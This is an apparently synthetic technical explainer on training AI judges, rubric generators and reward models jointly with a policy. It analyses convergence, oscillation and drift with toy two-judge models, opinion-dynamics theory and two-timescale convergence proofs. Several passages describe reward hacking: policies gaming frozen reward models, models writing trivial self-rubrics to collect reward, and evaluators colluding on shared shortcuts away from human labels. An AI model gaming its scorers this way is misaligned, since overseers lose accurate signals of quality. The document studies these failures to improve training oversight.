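# Training AI judges and reward models together: convergence, oscillation, drift and collusion

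## The parts that score a model, and how they come to be trained together

A large language model first learns to predict text, and developers then shape its behaviour in post-training. In much of post-training, the model answers a prompt, something scores the answer, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The model that produces the answers is called the policy. For arithmetic or code, the scorer can be a short program that compares the answer with a known result or runs a set of tests. No such program exists for an essay or a proof written in prose, so developers use other trained models as scorers. These models are evaluator components, a term that covers any learned part that helps produce the score. The score should track the human signal, which is either the preferences people express between answers or the correctness labels experts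 assign.

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains one evaluator on human comparisons, freezes it, and then trains the policy against it. Many pipelines of 2025 and 2026 have several evaluators and keep training them jointly, meaning that the update of one component depends on the current state of another that is also changing. Joint training addresses a weakness of frozen evaluators, but it also creates a new risk that two models learning from each other may come to agree while both are wrong.

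### How a score changes a policy

A policy is a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Policy gradient methods, a form of reinforcement learning, sample answers from the policy, score them, and adjust the model's weights to make better-scoring answers more probable and worse-scoring ones less so. The policy receives only the score, so a high score has the same effect whether the judge gave it for a good reason or a bad one. Most pipelines also subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, called the KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence used to measure the distance. *Controllable AI* (2026) notes that this penalty limits how far the policy drifts but does not fix a faulty reward.

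Most of the systems described below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares a group of answers to the same prompt. The policy writes the answers, and the evaluator gives them scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each answer's advantage is $A_i = (r_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the group's mean score and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, with a cap on how much credit a single update can give. Scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 give advantages of roughly 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If all four answers score 0.9, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. GRPO can also train evaluators that write text, since a developer can reward a verdict or a rubric like any other output.

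### One prompt, from rubric to verdict

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of the division of labour. The prompt opens with a sentence about the death and suffering that wars cause, then asks whether a thumb war is physically or psychologically violent. One candidate answer is about armed conflict. The other, which the benchmark labels as better, calls a thumb war a harmless pastime.

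A rubric generator reads the prompt and writes the criteria. Here it wrote six, two of them hard rules: the answer must say whether a thumb war is violence, and it must consider both physical and psychological harm. A judge then read the prompt, both answers and the rubric, found that the armed-conflict answer never mentioned thumb wars, and chose the other. Two other judges worked without a rubric. One picked the armed-conflict answer, and the other produced confused reasoning and reached no decision. The researchers chose this case to show their system at its best, so it is little evidence of average accuracy. It does show how much the rubric generator and the judge depend on each other, since one line of the rubric decided the verdict, and only because the judge applied it.

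Other pipelines have other parts:

| Component | What it reads | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A prompt and an answer | A number; a "generative" reward model writes out its reasoning first |
| Judge | A prompt, one or more answers, often a rubric | A verdict or a score |
| Rubric generator | A prompt, sometimes the candidate answers too | Criteria, often with weights |
| Verifier | A problem and a proposed answer | Whether the answer is correct, often with an analysis |
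| Meta-verifier | The verifier's analysis | A score for that analysis |
| Critic | A prompt and a draft answer | Written feedback for a revision |

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) added a second model, the meta-verifier, in *DeepSeekMath-V2* to check the errors that the verifier cites. They did this because a verifier rewarded only for its final grade can correctly mark a flawed proof as flawed while citing errors that do not exist.

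Training a critic involves a similar choice. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares three rewards. The first scores the critique on whether it is specific, faithful and actionable. The second scores only the result: 1 if the revised answer beats the draft, 0.5 if the two are about equal, and 0 if it is worse. Because the second reward ignores the content of the critique, a useless comment gets full marks whenever the revision happens to be better than the draft. The third scores the critique and revision together.

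### Why developers train the evaluators too

A frozen judge becomes less useful as the policy it scores improves. Early in training, the policy's answers differ a lot, and broad criteria such as clarity or helpfulness are enough to separate them. Later, most answers meet those criteria, and the differences that still matter are details such as a missed constraint or one bad step in the reasoning. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), from Tsinghua University and Tencent, explains why this weakens training. When a little probability moves from one answer to another for the same prompt, the gain in expected score per unit of probability moved is exactly the gap between the two answers' scores. The training signal therefore disappears as the gaps shrink to zero, and if the judge scores the worse answer higher, the policy moves in the wrong direction.

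In the same work, the researchers tested the idea directly. After one round of training, they trained the policy further under two rubric generators, one fitted to the original policy's answers and one updated on the new policy's answers. The updated generator produced larger gains on the open-ended generation benchmarks. Training the generator further on the original policy's answers could make the generator worse. The test covered only one additional round with 8-billion-parameter models, and another language model did the grading. Still, a model trained this way now answers all the AI queries in WeChat Search, tens of millions a day.

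High accuracy on a fixed test set gives an evaluator only limited protection against going stale. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that two evaluators with the same error rate can push a policy in different directions if they make errors on different pairs of answers, and that the pairs that matter are those the current policy produces. The paper offers this as a possible explanation for its results but does not measure the effect.

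Joint training does not automatically fix staleness either. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained one model alternately as policy and as rubric generator, in phases of fixed length, and checked 100 prompts at intervals. The share of prompts on which every answer got an identical score was 27% at step 600 and 44% at step 1,000. Average benchmark performance rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 over the second half of training. Identical scores can mean that the rubric is too coarse or that the policy now writes the same answer every time, and a fixed schedule does not distinguish between the two. *EvoRS* (2026) reports better results for a system that revises its reward in response to failures in the policy's output. On writing tasks, patterns of reward hacking (high scores without the quality they should reflect) increased under fixed rubrics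 and under a baseline with changing rubrics, but stayed lower under EvoRS.

The other motive for joint training is that separately trained parts may work poorly together. A rubric generator trained without a particular judge may produce criteria that the judge cannot apply. Xu and colleagues report that a jointly trained generator and judge averaged 74.8 across their evaluator benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for a separately trained pair. Part of that difference may come from reinforcement learning rather than better fit, because the separate pair was trained only to imitate examples, while the joint pair was trained with both methods.

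*EvoLM* (2026) trains rubric generators with one judge or with five, then switches judges. With an 8-billion-parameter judge that neither had trained with, the best five-judge generator scored 66.1% on JudgeBench and the single-judge generator 63.4%. On RewardBench 2, the single-judge generator was slightly ahead, 62.4% to 61.9%. A generator therefore seems to adapt to its judge, but the drop in score from switching judges varies by test and can be small.

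A developer can get some of this fit by training only one part. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) keeps the judge fixed and gives the rubric generator a reward of 1 when the human-preferred answer scores strictly higher under its rubric, and 0 for a tie or a reversal. The generator adapts to the judge, as in ordinary training against a fixed target.

### Four ways to couple the parts

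What each component is rewarded for matters more than the number of components. There are four basic arrangements, and real systems often mix them.

*A shared human label.* On the thumb-war prompt, the judge gets a reward of 1 if it picks the answer people preferred, and the rubric generator gets 1 if its rubric led the judge to that pick. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) does the same, but its judge scores each answer separately. People's preferences enter both rewards, so this is the most firmly grounded of the four. But the label constrains only the final verdict, so a rubric that leads the judge to the right answer for an irrelevant reason, such as the answer's length, gets the same reward on that prompt as one that identifies the actual difference between the answers.

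*Agreement with another component.* In *DeepSeekMath-V2* the model that writes a proof also grades it, and part of its reward depends on how closely that grade matches the verifier's. This discourages the model from declaring its own bad proofs complete. But if the verifier passes a flawed proof, the model earns the matching reward by passing it too. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) rewards its evaluator for choosing rubrics that lead the report-writing model to produce consistent reports. Consistency is easy to measure and needs no human label, but the reports can be consistently wrong.

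*Defeat of another component.* *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a student model to imitate a teacher using the teacher's text, without access to its internals. A discriminator learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and its output serves as the student's reward. The discriminator's training data changes as the student changes. If that data comes only from the latest student, the discriminator can stop detecting faults it used to catch, and the student can then return to them. The paper's remedy is to keep a pool of old answers and mix a fixed proportion of them into the discriminator's data.

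One set of weights can both produce answers and judge them. *SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) has a model answer questions that a simple rule can mark, then reuses the marked answers to teach the same model to judge. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the arrangement in a leading laboratory's pipeline. For tasks that are hard to verify, the network that writes the answers also serves as the generative reward model, and training improves both skills together using a small set of human annotations. Because the roles share weights, an update aimed at one also changes the other. A model that writes its own rubric and earns reward for meeting it can also write a few trivial criteria and meet them all. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) identifies this hazard and therefore also scores each answer against a reference rubric from outside.

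The timing of updates is a separate choice. Chen and colleagues list some systems that optimise a single shared model, others that alternate between updating components, and one that updates both sides at every step.

### How this differs from exploiting a frozen reward model

The best-known failure in this area occurs when a model is trained against a reward model that stays fixed. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on mathematics this way, and the training reward climbed to nearly 1.0 while the answers got worse. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 38.5% to 24.8%. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the paper reports a fall from 54.9% to 38.9%, although the five final scores it lists average about 29%. When the researchers kept updating the reward model during training, the Qwen model reached 58.0% and its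 reward stayed near 0.5.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training teaches the policy to pass the rubric as the training judge applies it, which is not the same as meeting the rubric's aim. In such cases, the policy finds a fault in a fixed scoring function. Because the function does not change, anyone with fresh human labels can locate the fault and measure the damage.

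Joint training removes that fixed reference point, so the evaluators' standard can change during training. This can happen even without a policy in the loop, as when a rubric generator and a judge train only on each other's output and a set of old preferences. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says joint updates reduce the staleness problem but warns that an evaluator and a policy that adapt too closely to each other, without outside grounding, can end up relying on the same shortcuts.

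The success of Hong and colleagues is consistent with that warning, because their system had outside grounding from a rule-based checker, which picked the correct answers that the reward model learned from. On a benchmark of marked answers, about 96% of those the checker accepted were right, although it recognised only 63% of the right ones. They showed that an updated reward model with a reliable source of correct examples beats a frozen one, but not whether it would hold up without that source. Most of the tasks that people build judges for have no such checker.

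When the evaluators are trained along with the policy, training may settle, or the components may keep changing in response to one another indefinitely. Convergence proofs for a learner with a fixed target do not automatically apply to two learners that are each other's target.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* illustrates why it matters where training settles, if it settles at all. Part of its rubric generator's reward is for criteria that split the current answers into passes and failures. Swapping every pass and failure would reverse the ranking of the answers but leave that part of the reward unchanged. Only the other part, which uses answers already ranked from best to worst, favours one ranking over its reverse.

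Training reward can rise whether the judges are improving or have only become easier to satisfy, so a developer can't tell which is happening from a rising reward alone.

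## Convergence, oscillation and drift in a model of two judges

Joint training can end in three ways. The components may converge to a fixed point, where the expected update of every component is zero. They may oscillate, adjusting to one another in cycles without settling. Or they may drift, staying in agreement while their common standard moves away from the human signal. A model of two judges, each represented by a single number, can produce all three outcomes.

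Let $a$ and $b$ be the two judges' errors. At 0 a judge scores answers as people would, above 0 it is too lenient, and below 0 it is too strict. At every training step each judge moves towards the other with weight $w$ and towards the human label with weight $\lambda$, and the step size $\eta$ scales the whole move:

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \eta\,[w(b_t - a_t) - \lambda a_t], \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t + \eta\,[w(a_t - b_t) - \lambda b_t]$$

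The $w$ term stands for any reward for agreeing with another component. The $\lambda$ term stands for training on an anchor, a set of fixed labels from outside the loop.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives the gap between the judges, $d = a - b$. Adding them and halving gives their mean error, $m$:

$$d_{t+1} = [1 - \eta(2w + \lambda)]\,d_t, \qquad m_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,m_t$$

The weight $w$ cancels out of the second equation because rewarding agreement moves $a$ and $b$ towards each other by equal amounts. This closes the gap between them but does not affect the mean error.

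With $\eta = 0.1$, $w = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, each step multiplies the gap by 0.795, so it halves about every three steps. The mean is multiplied by only 0.995 and takes about 138 steps to halve. With $\lambda = 0$, each step multiplies the gap by 0.8, but the mean never moves, so judges that start with errors of 0.6 and 0.2 both end at 0.4. Every point where $a = b$ is then a fixed point, and the one the judges converge to depends only on their starting errors.

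### Noise and a shared push

Real updates are noisy because each one comes from a small batch of examples. Suppose the bracket in each judge's update also contains a random term with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independent between judges and between steps. After multiplication by $\eta$, this term adds noise with variance 0.01 to each judge at each step, and noise with variance 0.005 to the mean of the two.

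With $\lambda = 0$, nothing removes these kicks from the mean. Their variance adds up to 50 over 10,000 steps, so the mean error has a standard deviation of about 7.1. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the anchor removes a little of the accumulated error at every step. The variance levels off at $0.005/(1 - 0.995^2)$, or about 0.50, and the standard deviation stays near 0.71 however long training runs.

The standard deviation of the gap between the judges is 0.24 without the anchor and 0.23 with it, so a developer who monitors only whether the judges agree would see nearly the same plot in both runs. Engineers found this behaviour long before language models, in networks of sensors and computers that average their readings. Xiao, Boyd and Kim (2007), in *Distributed average consensus with least-mean-square deviation*, showed that with noise at every node, the disagreement settles to a steady value while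 the average takes a random walk. The variance of that walk grows in proportion to time whatever averaging weights the designer picks, so choosing weights that improve agreement can't stop the drift.

Noise at least has no preferred direction. A shared push does. Two judges built from the same pretrained model may both overrate long or confident answers, and training may reinforce the habit in both. Add a constant $\beta$ to each bracket to represent a push towards leniency. It cancels in the gap, and the mean becomes

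$$m_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,m_t + \eta\beta$$

which settles at $m = \beta/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0$ the mean instead rises by $\eta\beta$ at every step, without limit. For a small push of $\beta = 0.02$:

| Quantity, with $\eta = 0.1$ and $w = 1$ | No anchor ($\lambda = 0$) | Anchor ($\lambda = 0.05$) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the gap | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Standard deviation of the mean after 10,000 steps | 7.1 | 0.71 |
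| Expected mean after 10,000 steps | 20 | 0.4 |

An anchor bounds the leniency but does not remove it. Doubling $\lambda$ halves the bias, but reduces the random wandering only by a factor of about 1.4. Lowering the learning rate $\eta$ also reduces the wandering. The shared bias then takes longer to build up, but it still reaches $\beta/\lambda$, which does not depend on $\eta$.

If only judge $a$ has the push, the judges disagree only slightly. The gap between them settles at $\beta/(2w+\lambda)$, about 0.01, while their mean error settles at $\beta/(2\lambda)$, or 0.2, so judge $b$ ends up with almost the same error as judge $a$. Raising $w$ shrinks the gap further but leaves the mean error unchanged. A stronger reward for agreement therefore makes a fault in one judge harder to detect from their disagreement.

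### Judges that oppose each other

Now drop the reward for agreement and let the judges oppose each other with strength $c$:

$$a_{t+1} = a_t - \eta(c\,b_t + \lambda a_t), \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t + \eta(c\,a_t - \lambda b_t)$$

When $b$ is lenient, $a$ becomes stricter. When $a$ is lenient, $b$ becomes more lenient, and when $a$ is strict, $b$ becomes stricter. If $a$ starts at 1 and $b$ at 0, then $b$ rises, which makes $a$ fall below zero. Then $b$ falls too, and $a$ rises again.

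With infinitely small steps and no anchor, the pair moves in a circle. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) uses this game as its smallest example, with one player minimising $xy$ and the other minimising $-xy$. The quantity $\tfrac{1}{2}(x^2 + y^2)$ stays constant along the path, so the players never get nearer to the centre.

Actual training takes finite steps, and then the order of the updates matters. In a simultaneous update both judges respond to each other's old position. The pair moves in a straight line along the tangent to the circle and lands slightly outside it. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the centre grows by a factor of $1 + \eta^2c^2$ per step, which for $c = 1$ is the result that Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved. At $\eta = 0.1$ that is 1%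 per step. One lap takes about 63 steps, and after 1,000 steps the judges are some 145 times as far out as they began. An anchor reverses the spiral only if

$$(1 - \eta\lambda)^2 + \eta^2c^2 < 1$$

which at $\eta = 0.1$ and $c = 1$ requires $\lambda$ above about 0.05. The threshold is roughly $\eta c^2/2$, so half the step size needs half the anchor.

In an alternating update, $a$ moves first and $b$ responds to $a$'s new position, which stops the outward spiral. When $\lambda = 0$, the quantity $a^2 + b^2 - \eta c\,ab$ stays constant, so the pair follows a slightly elongated ellipse, and at $\eta = 0.1$ its distance from the centre varies by less than 3%. Gidel and colleagues proved that the alternating version stays bounded without converging. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) extends the result to two-player zero-sum games with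 many parameters, where the strategies approximately cycle and roughly keep their distance from equilibrium. The step size still has a limit, which *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) gives as 2 divided by the largest singular value of the matrix that couples the players, or $2/c$ here.

Alternating updates also converge with a weaker anchor. The distance shrinks by a factor of $1 - \eta\lambda$ per step on average, so any positive $\lambda$ makes the judges converge, including values at which simultaneous updates would still diverge. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Yu, 2019) gives formal evidence that alternating updates converge better for a wider family of gradient methods.

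Noise disrupts this cycle, however. Alternation preserves the pair's distance from the centre, including any distance that noise adds, so the pair tends to drift outward. With the same unit noise as before and no anchor, the pair is typically about 14 from the centre after 10,000 steps.

Two other remedies from Gidel and colleagues work on the noiseless game without an anchor. The first averages each judge's parameters over the whole run. Under alternating updates the average approaches the centre even though the judges keep circling, but under simultaneous updates it diverges with them. The second, extrapolation, computes the update at a trial point one step ahead and applies it from the original position. At $\eta = 0.1$ this multiplies the squared distance to the centre by 0.9901 per step, so the judges spiral inwards.

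The analysis so far assumes that the cycle is centred on the human signal, but the opposition between the judges does not guarantee this. In a variant from Letcher and colleagues, the players minimise $x(y-q)$ and $-(x-p)y$, which moves the centre to $(p, q)$. Suppose the judges' rewards set $p = q = 1$. An anchor of $\lambda = 0.1$ stops the spiral, even with simultaneous updates, but the judges settle at about 1.09 and 0.89, with a mean error of 0.99. An anchor strong enough to end the oscillation can therefore be much too weak to correct the judges' error.

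### The same analysis for many parameters

Real components have billions of parameters, but the same arithmetic applies close to a fixed point. Let $x$ be the vector of all the parameters, and let $\xi(x)$ collect the gradients of each component's own loss with respect to its own parameters. A simultaneous update is $x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,\xi(x_t)$. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\xi$, which describe how a change in any parameter alters the updates to the others. Each step multiplies a small displacement along an eigenvector of $J$ with eigenvalue $\mu$ by $1 - \eta\mu$. The fixed point attracts nearby settings when all these multipliers are smaller than 1 in absolute value.

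With agreement, opposition and an anchor all present, the two judges have

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} w+\lambda & c-w \\ -c-w & w+\lambda \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mu = w + \lambda \pm \sqrt{w^2 - c^2}$$

and each of the three outcomes has its own pattern of eigenvalues:

| Outcome | $w$ | $\lambda$ | $c$ | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence to the human signal | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 and 2.05 |
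| Drift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 2 |
| Oscillation | 0 | 0 | 1 | $i$ and $-i$ |

A zero eigenvalue marks a direction with no restoring force, so noise or a shared bias can make the components drift along it. Eigenvalues with nonzero imaginary parts produce rotation. Even judges trained only to agree can oscillate if the step size is too large for the strength of the coupling. At $\eta = 0.1$, $w = 10$ and $\lambda = 0$, each step multiplies the gap between the judges by exactly $-1$, so they overshoot and swap places every time.

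Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, showed how to separate the two kinds of force in any such system. Their matrix, which they call the game's Hessian and the 2019 version calls the Jacobian, splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part $S$ and an antisymmetric part $A$:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}(J + J^{\mathsf T}), \qquad A = \tfrac{1}{2}(J - J^{\mathsf T})$$

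For the two judges, $S$ contains $w$ and $\lambda$, and $A$ contains only $c$. When $A$ is zero everywhere, the components play a potential game, in which they all descend one common function. When $S$ is zero, they play a Hamiltonian game, which conserves a quantity and so cycles. Most games combine a potential part and a Hamiltonian part.

The common function of two judges that don't oppose each other is

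$$\phi(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}w(a-b)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(a^2+b^2)$$

Without the anchor, $\phi$ reaches its minimum of zero wherever the judges agree, whether their shared error is 0 or 20. An optimiser can therefore minimise this loss completely and leave both judges wrong. Guarantees that gradient descent converges in potential games don't rule this out, because they concern the function the components share, which may not include the human signal.

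Letcher and colleagues call a fixed point stable if $J$ is invertible and $u^{\mathsf T}Ju \ge 0$ for every direction $u$. The antisymmetric part of $J$ contributes nothing to $u^{\mathsf T}Ju$, so the sign condition depends only on $S$. They deliberately keep the condition weak enough to include the centre of the pure cycling game, even though plain simultaneous updates spiral away from that centre at any step size. A developer who wants training to settle therefore needs more than this kind of stability. The losses also don't help much in judging progress because, as the same researchers note, components with different losses have no single objective to measure it by.

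Mixing the forces can stop the drift and still leave both judges wrong. With $w = 1$, $c = 0.5$ and no anchor, the eigenvalues are about 0.13 and 1.87. Both are positive, so the judges stop drifting, but they settle at the centre of the opposing game. If that centre is at 1 for both judges, each ends with an error of 1.

### Older models of how groups reach agreement

Social scientists studied almost the same equations decades earlier. In the model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them, so that $x_{t+1} = Wx_t$, where each row of $W$ sums to 1. If everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly, and at least one person gives some weight to their own view, all opinions converge to

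$$x_\infty = \sum_k \pi_k\,x_k(0)$$

where $\pi_k$ measures how central person $k$ is in the network. The second-largest eigenvalue of $W$, in absolute value, sets the speed. The two judges with $\lambda = 0$ are a DeGroot model in which each gives itself a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Their influence is equal, which is why starting errors of 0.6 and 0.2 produced 0.4.

The truth does not appear in the formula, so a group can reach it only through the initial opinions. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) shows that when people each start with an independent noisy signal of the truth, their consensus gets arbitrarily close to the truth as more people join, provided that even the largest individual share of influence shrinks to zero. If one person keeps a fixed share, it does not. How fast the group agrees is unrelated to whether it is right.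 A training pipeline fits the conditions for reaching the truth poorly. It has only a handful of components, so at least one must have substantial influence, and several are often built on the same pretrained model, so their initial errors are unlikely to be independent.

Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, added a persistent pull from outside the discussion. In a common form of their model, each person mixes the group's current opinions, with weight $\alpha$, and their own starting opinion, with weight $1-\alpha$:

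$$x_{t+1} = \alpha W x_t + (1-\alpha)\,x_0$$

Opinions settle, but usually on different values. For two people who each listen only to the other, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and starting errors of 0.6 and 0.2, the final errors are about 0.47 and 0.33, and their mean stays at 0.4. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the final opinions approach DeGroot's consensus.

Friedkin and Johnsen's equation resembles the one for the anchored judges, but in their model people are pulled back towards their initial opinions, while the judges are pulled towards the human label. A KL penalty works as in Friedkin and Johnsen's model, because it pulls a judge back towards its reference copy. It would prevent unlimited drift but preserve whatever bias the reference copy had.

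Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause studied the second kind in *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour* (2006), where some people are drawn directly to the truth and everyone exchanges opinions. Under weak conditions on the exchange, the whole group reaches the truth if every person is drawn to it, however slightly. Under certain conditions, one truth seeker can lead all the others there. Kurz and Rambau (2014) later studied a model in which people average only with others whose opinions are already fairly close. They proved, under mild assumptions, that the truth seekers reach the truth even when other people are not drawn to it.

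If only $a$ has an anchor and there is no shared push, both judges still approach zero because $b$ follows $a$, but at about half the speed. With a shared push of $\beta = 0.02$, the single anchor has to counteract the push on both judges, and they settle at about 0.8 instead of 0.4. One anchored judge can therefore guide a group much more easily when the group has no bias of its own.

### What the linear model leaves out

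Experiments in which language models discuss a question suggest where averaging fails, but they are only a rough guide to joint training because the models exchange text while their weights stay fixed. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, had 20 agents, all running Gemini 2.0 Flash, debate topics such as bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. Disagreement halved about as fast as DeGroot's model predicts. But the final opinion, classed as for, neutral or against, matched the forecast of DeGroot's model 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Groups drifted against bitcoin and in favour of veganism, largely regardless of their starting opinions.

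A shared push would have roughly this effect, except that these opinions came to rest. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) proposed that this happens because each agent has an internal belief that keeps pulling on it, whatever its neighbours write. The update has the same form as the anchored judges', with the internal belief in place of the human label. When fitted to medical diagnosis debates among three agents, it explained 44% of the variance in the step-by-step changes of unseen runs for Llama-3.1-70B, against about 5% for the two older models. For gpt-oss-20b it did far worse than either. The sample had only ten cases per model, and the difference between model families suggests that no single linear rule covers them all.

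The two-judge model is also linear, so it has no tipping points, and halving $\beta$ halves the bias. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) reports a more abrupt effect. Individual bias and the tendency to conform combine to lock a group into a biased consensus once the randomness in the agents' answers is low enough, whereas in the two-judge model less noise is always better. Real agents can also stop changing their answers. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), 94–99% of the groups that began in disagreement were unanimous by the twelfth round of debate, and few agents switched after that.

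Two omissions matter more for training. First, the model treats a judge's error as a single number. A judge can be accurate on arithmetic and lenient on essays, and human labels for arithmetic may do little to correct the essay grades. Labels supply a restoring force only in the directions they cover, and the Jacobian may keep an eigenvalue of zero in the others. Second, the model assumes the labels are correct. If they have an error of $h$, the mean settles at $h + \beta/\lambda$.

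The other is the policy. A constant $\beta$ treats the push towards leniency as fixed, but a policy in training learns to produce whatever the judges overrate, and lenient judges overrate more. Suppose instead that the push is $\kappa m$, proportional to the current leniency. The mean is then multiplied by $1 - \eta(\lambda - \kappa)$ at each step, and if $\kappa$ exceeds $\lambda$, the error grows exponentially despite the human labels. With $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\kappa = 0.06$, it doubles about every 700 steps. In practice scores have a ceiling, so the growth would end with judges that accept nearly everything. The size of $\kappa$ in a real pipeline depends partly on how quickly the policy learns compared with its judges, which the model can't show because it gives every component the same step size.

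## What it takes for a fast learner and a slow learner to converge

When all components learn at the same speed, each has to adjust to a target that moves as fast as it does. If one learns much faster than the other, it can nearly settle before its target moves. Researchers call this timescale separation. It lets them analyze the fast component as if the slow one were fixed, and the slow component as if the fast one had already settled. The standard theorem comes from Borkar's *Stochastic approximation with two time scales* (1997). Stochastic approximation means solving an equation by taking many small steps based on noisy measurements. Training on small batches is one case, where the equation to solve is that the expected update equals zero.

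### The theorem and its proof

Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the slow component, for instance a rubric generator, and $\omega$ those of the fast one, for instance a judge. At step $n$ they change as follows:

$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n + s_n\,[h(\theta_n,\omega_n) + M_n], \qquad \omega_{n+1} = \omega_n + f_n\,[g(\theta_n,\omega_n) + N_n]$$

Here $h$ and $g$ are the expected updates, $M_n$ and $N_n$ are noise, and $s_n$ and $f_n$ are the slow and fast step sizes. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, restate the theorem with six assumptions:

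1. The functions $h$ and $g$ are Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in the parameters changes the expected update by at most a fixed multiple of that amount.
2. The step sizes satisfy $\sum s_n = \sum f_n = \infty$, $\sum s_n^2 < \infty$, $\sum f_n^2 < \infty$ and $s_n/f_n \to 0$.
3. The sums $\sum s_n M_n$ and $\sum f_n N_n$ converge. Randomly drawn batches with bounded gradients meet this condition.
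4. For every fixed $\theta$, the equation $\omega' = g(\theta,\omega)$ has a single resting point $\omega^*(\theta)$ that attracts $\omega$ from anywhere, and $\omega^*$ is Lipschitz in $\theta$.
5. The equation $\theta' = h(\theta,\omega^*(\theta))$ also has a single resting point $\theta^*$ that attracts $\theta$ from anywhere.
6. Both sets of parameters stay bounded.

Under these assumptions, $(\theta_n,\omega_n)$ converges to $(\theta^*,\omega^*(\theta^*))$ with probability 1.

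The infinite sums in the second assumption let each component travel any distance, and the finite sums of squares keep the total variance of the noise finite. Steps of $s_n = 1/n$ and $f_n = n^{-0.6}$ meet every condition. The fast steps are then 16 times as large as the slow ones at step 1,000 and 251 times as large at step 1,000,000. The theorem requires this ratio to grow without limit, so a fixed ratio does not satisfy it, however large.

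The proof replaces the noisy steps with smooth paths, using two clocks. On the fast clock, step $n$ lasts $f_n$ units of time. Over a stretch of fixed length on this clock, the slow component moves a distance proportional to $s_n/f_n$, which tends to zero. The noise over the stretch also tends to zero, because its weighted sum converges. So the fast component nearly follows $\omega' = g(\theta,\omega)$ with $\theta$ frozen, and by the fourth assumption it moves towards $\omega^*(\theta)$. That target moves less and less in each stretch, and the distance between $\omega_n$ and $\omega^*(\theta_n)$ shrinks to zero.

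On the slow clock, step $n$ lasts $s_n$ units. As $n$ grows, each unit contains more fast time, so the fast component has nearly caught up with $\omega^*(\theta_n)$. Because $h$ is Lipschitz, replacing $\omega_n$ with $\omega^*(\theta_n)$ inside $h$ causes an error that vanishes. The slow component therefore follows $\theta' = h(\theta,\omega^*(\theta))$ to $\theta^*$, and the fast one converges to $\omega^*(\theta^*)$. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a nested loop in which the outer loop does not wait for the inner one to finish.

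### Actor-critic learning in both orders

Reinforcement learning has the best-studied pair of this kind. In an actor-critic method the actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the total future cost (or reward) to expect from each state under that policy. After a move from state $i$ to state $j$, the critic updates its estimate $V$:

$$V(i) \leftarrow V(i) + f_n\,[\text{cost} + \gamma V(j) - V(i)]$$

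where $\gamma < 1$ discounts later costs. With the actor held still, the estimates settle on the true value of the current policy. The slow actor then shifts probability towards the actions with the lowest estimated cost. Together they approximate policy iteration, a classical algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Vidyasagar (2026), in *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, gives actor-critic learning as an example of a system that is unstable when both parts run at the same speed and stable once the critic is fast enough.

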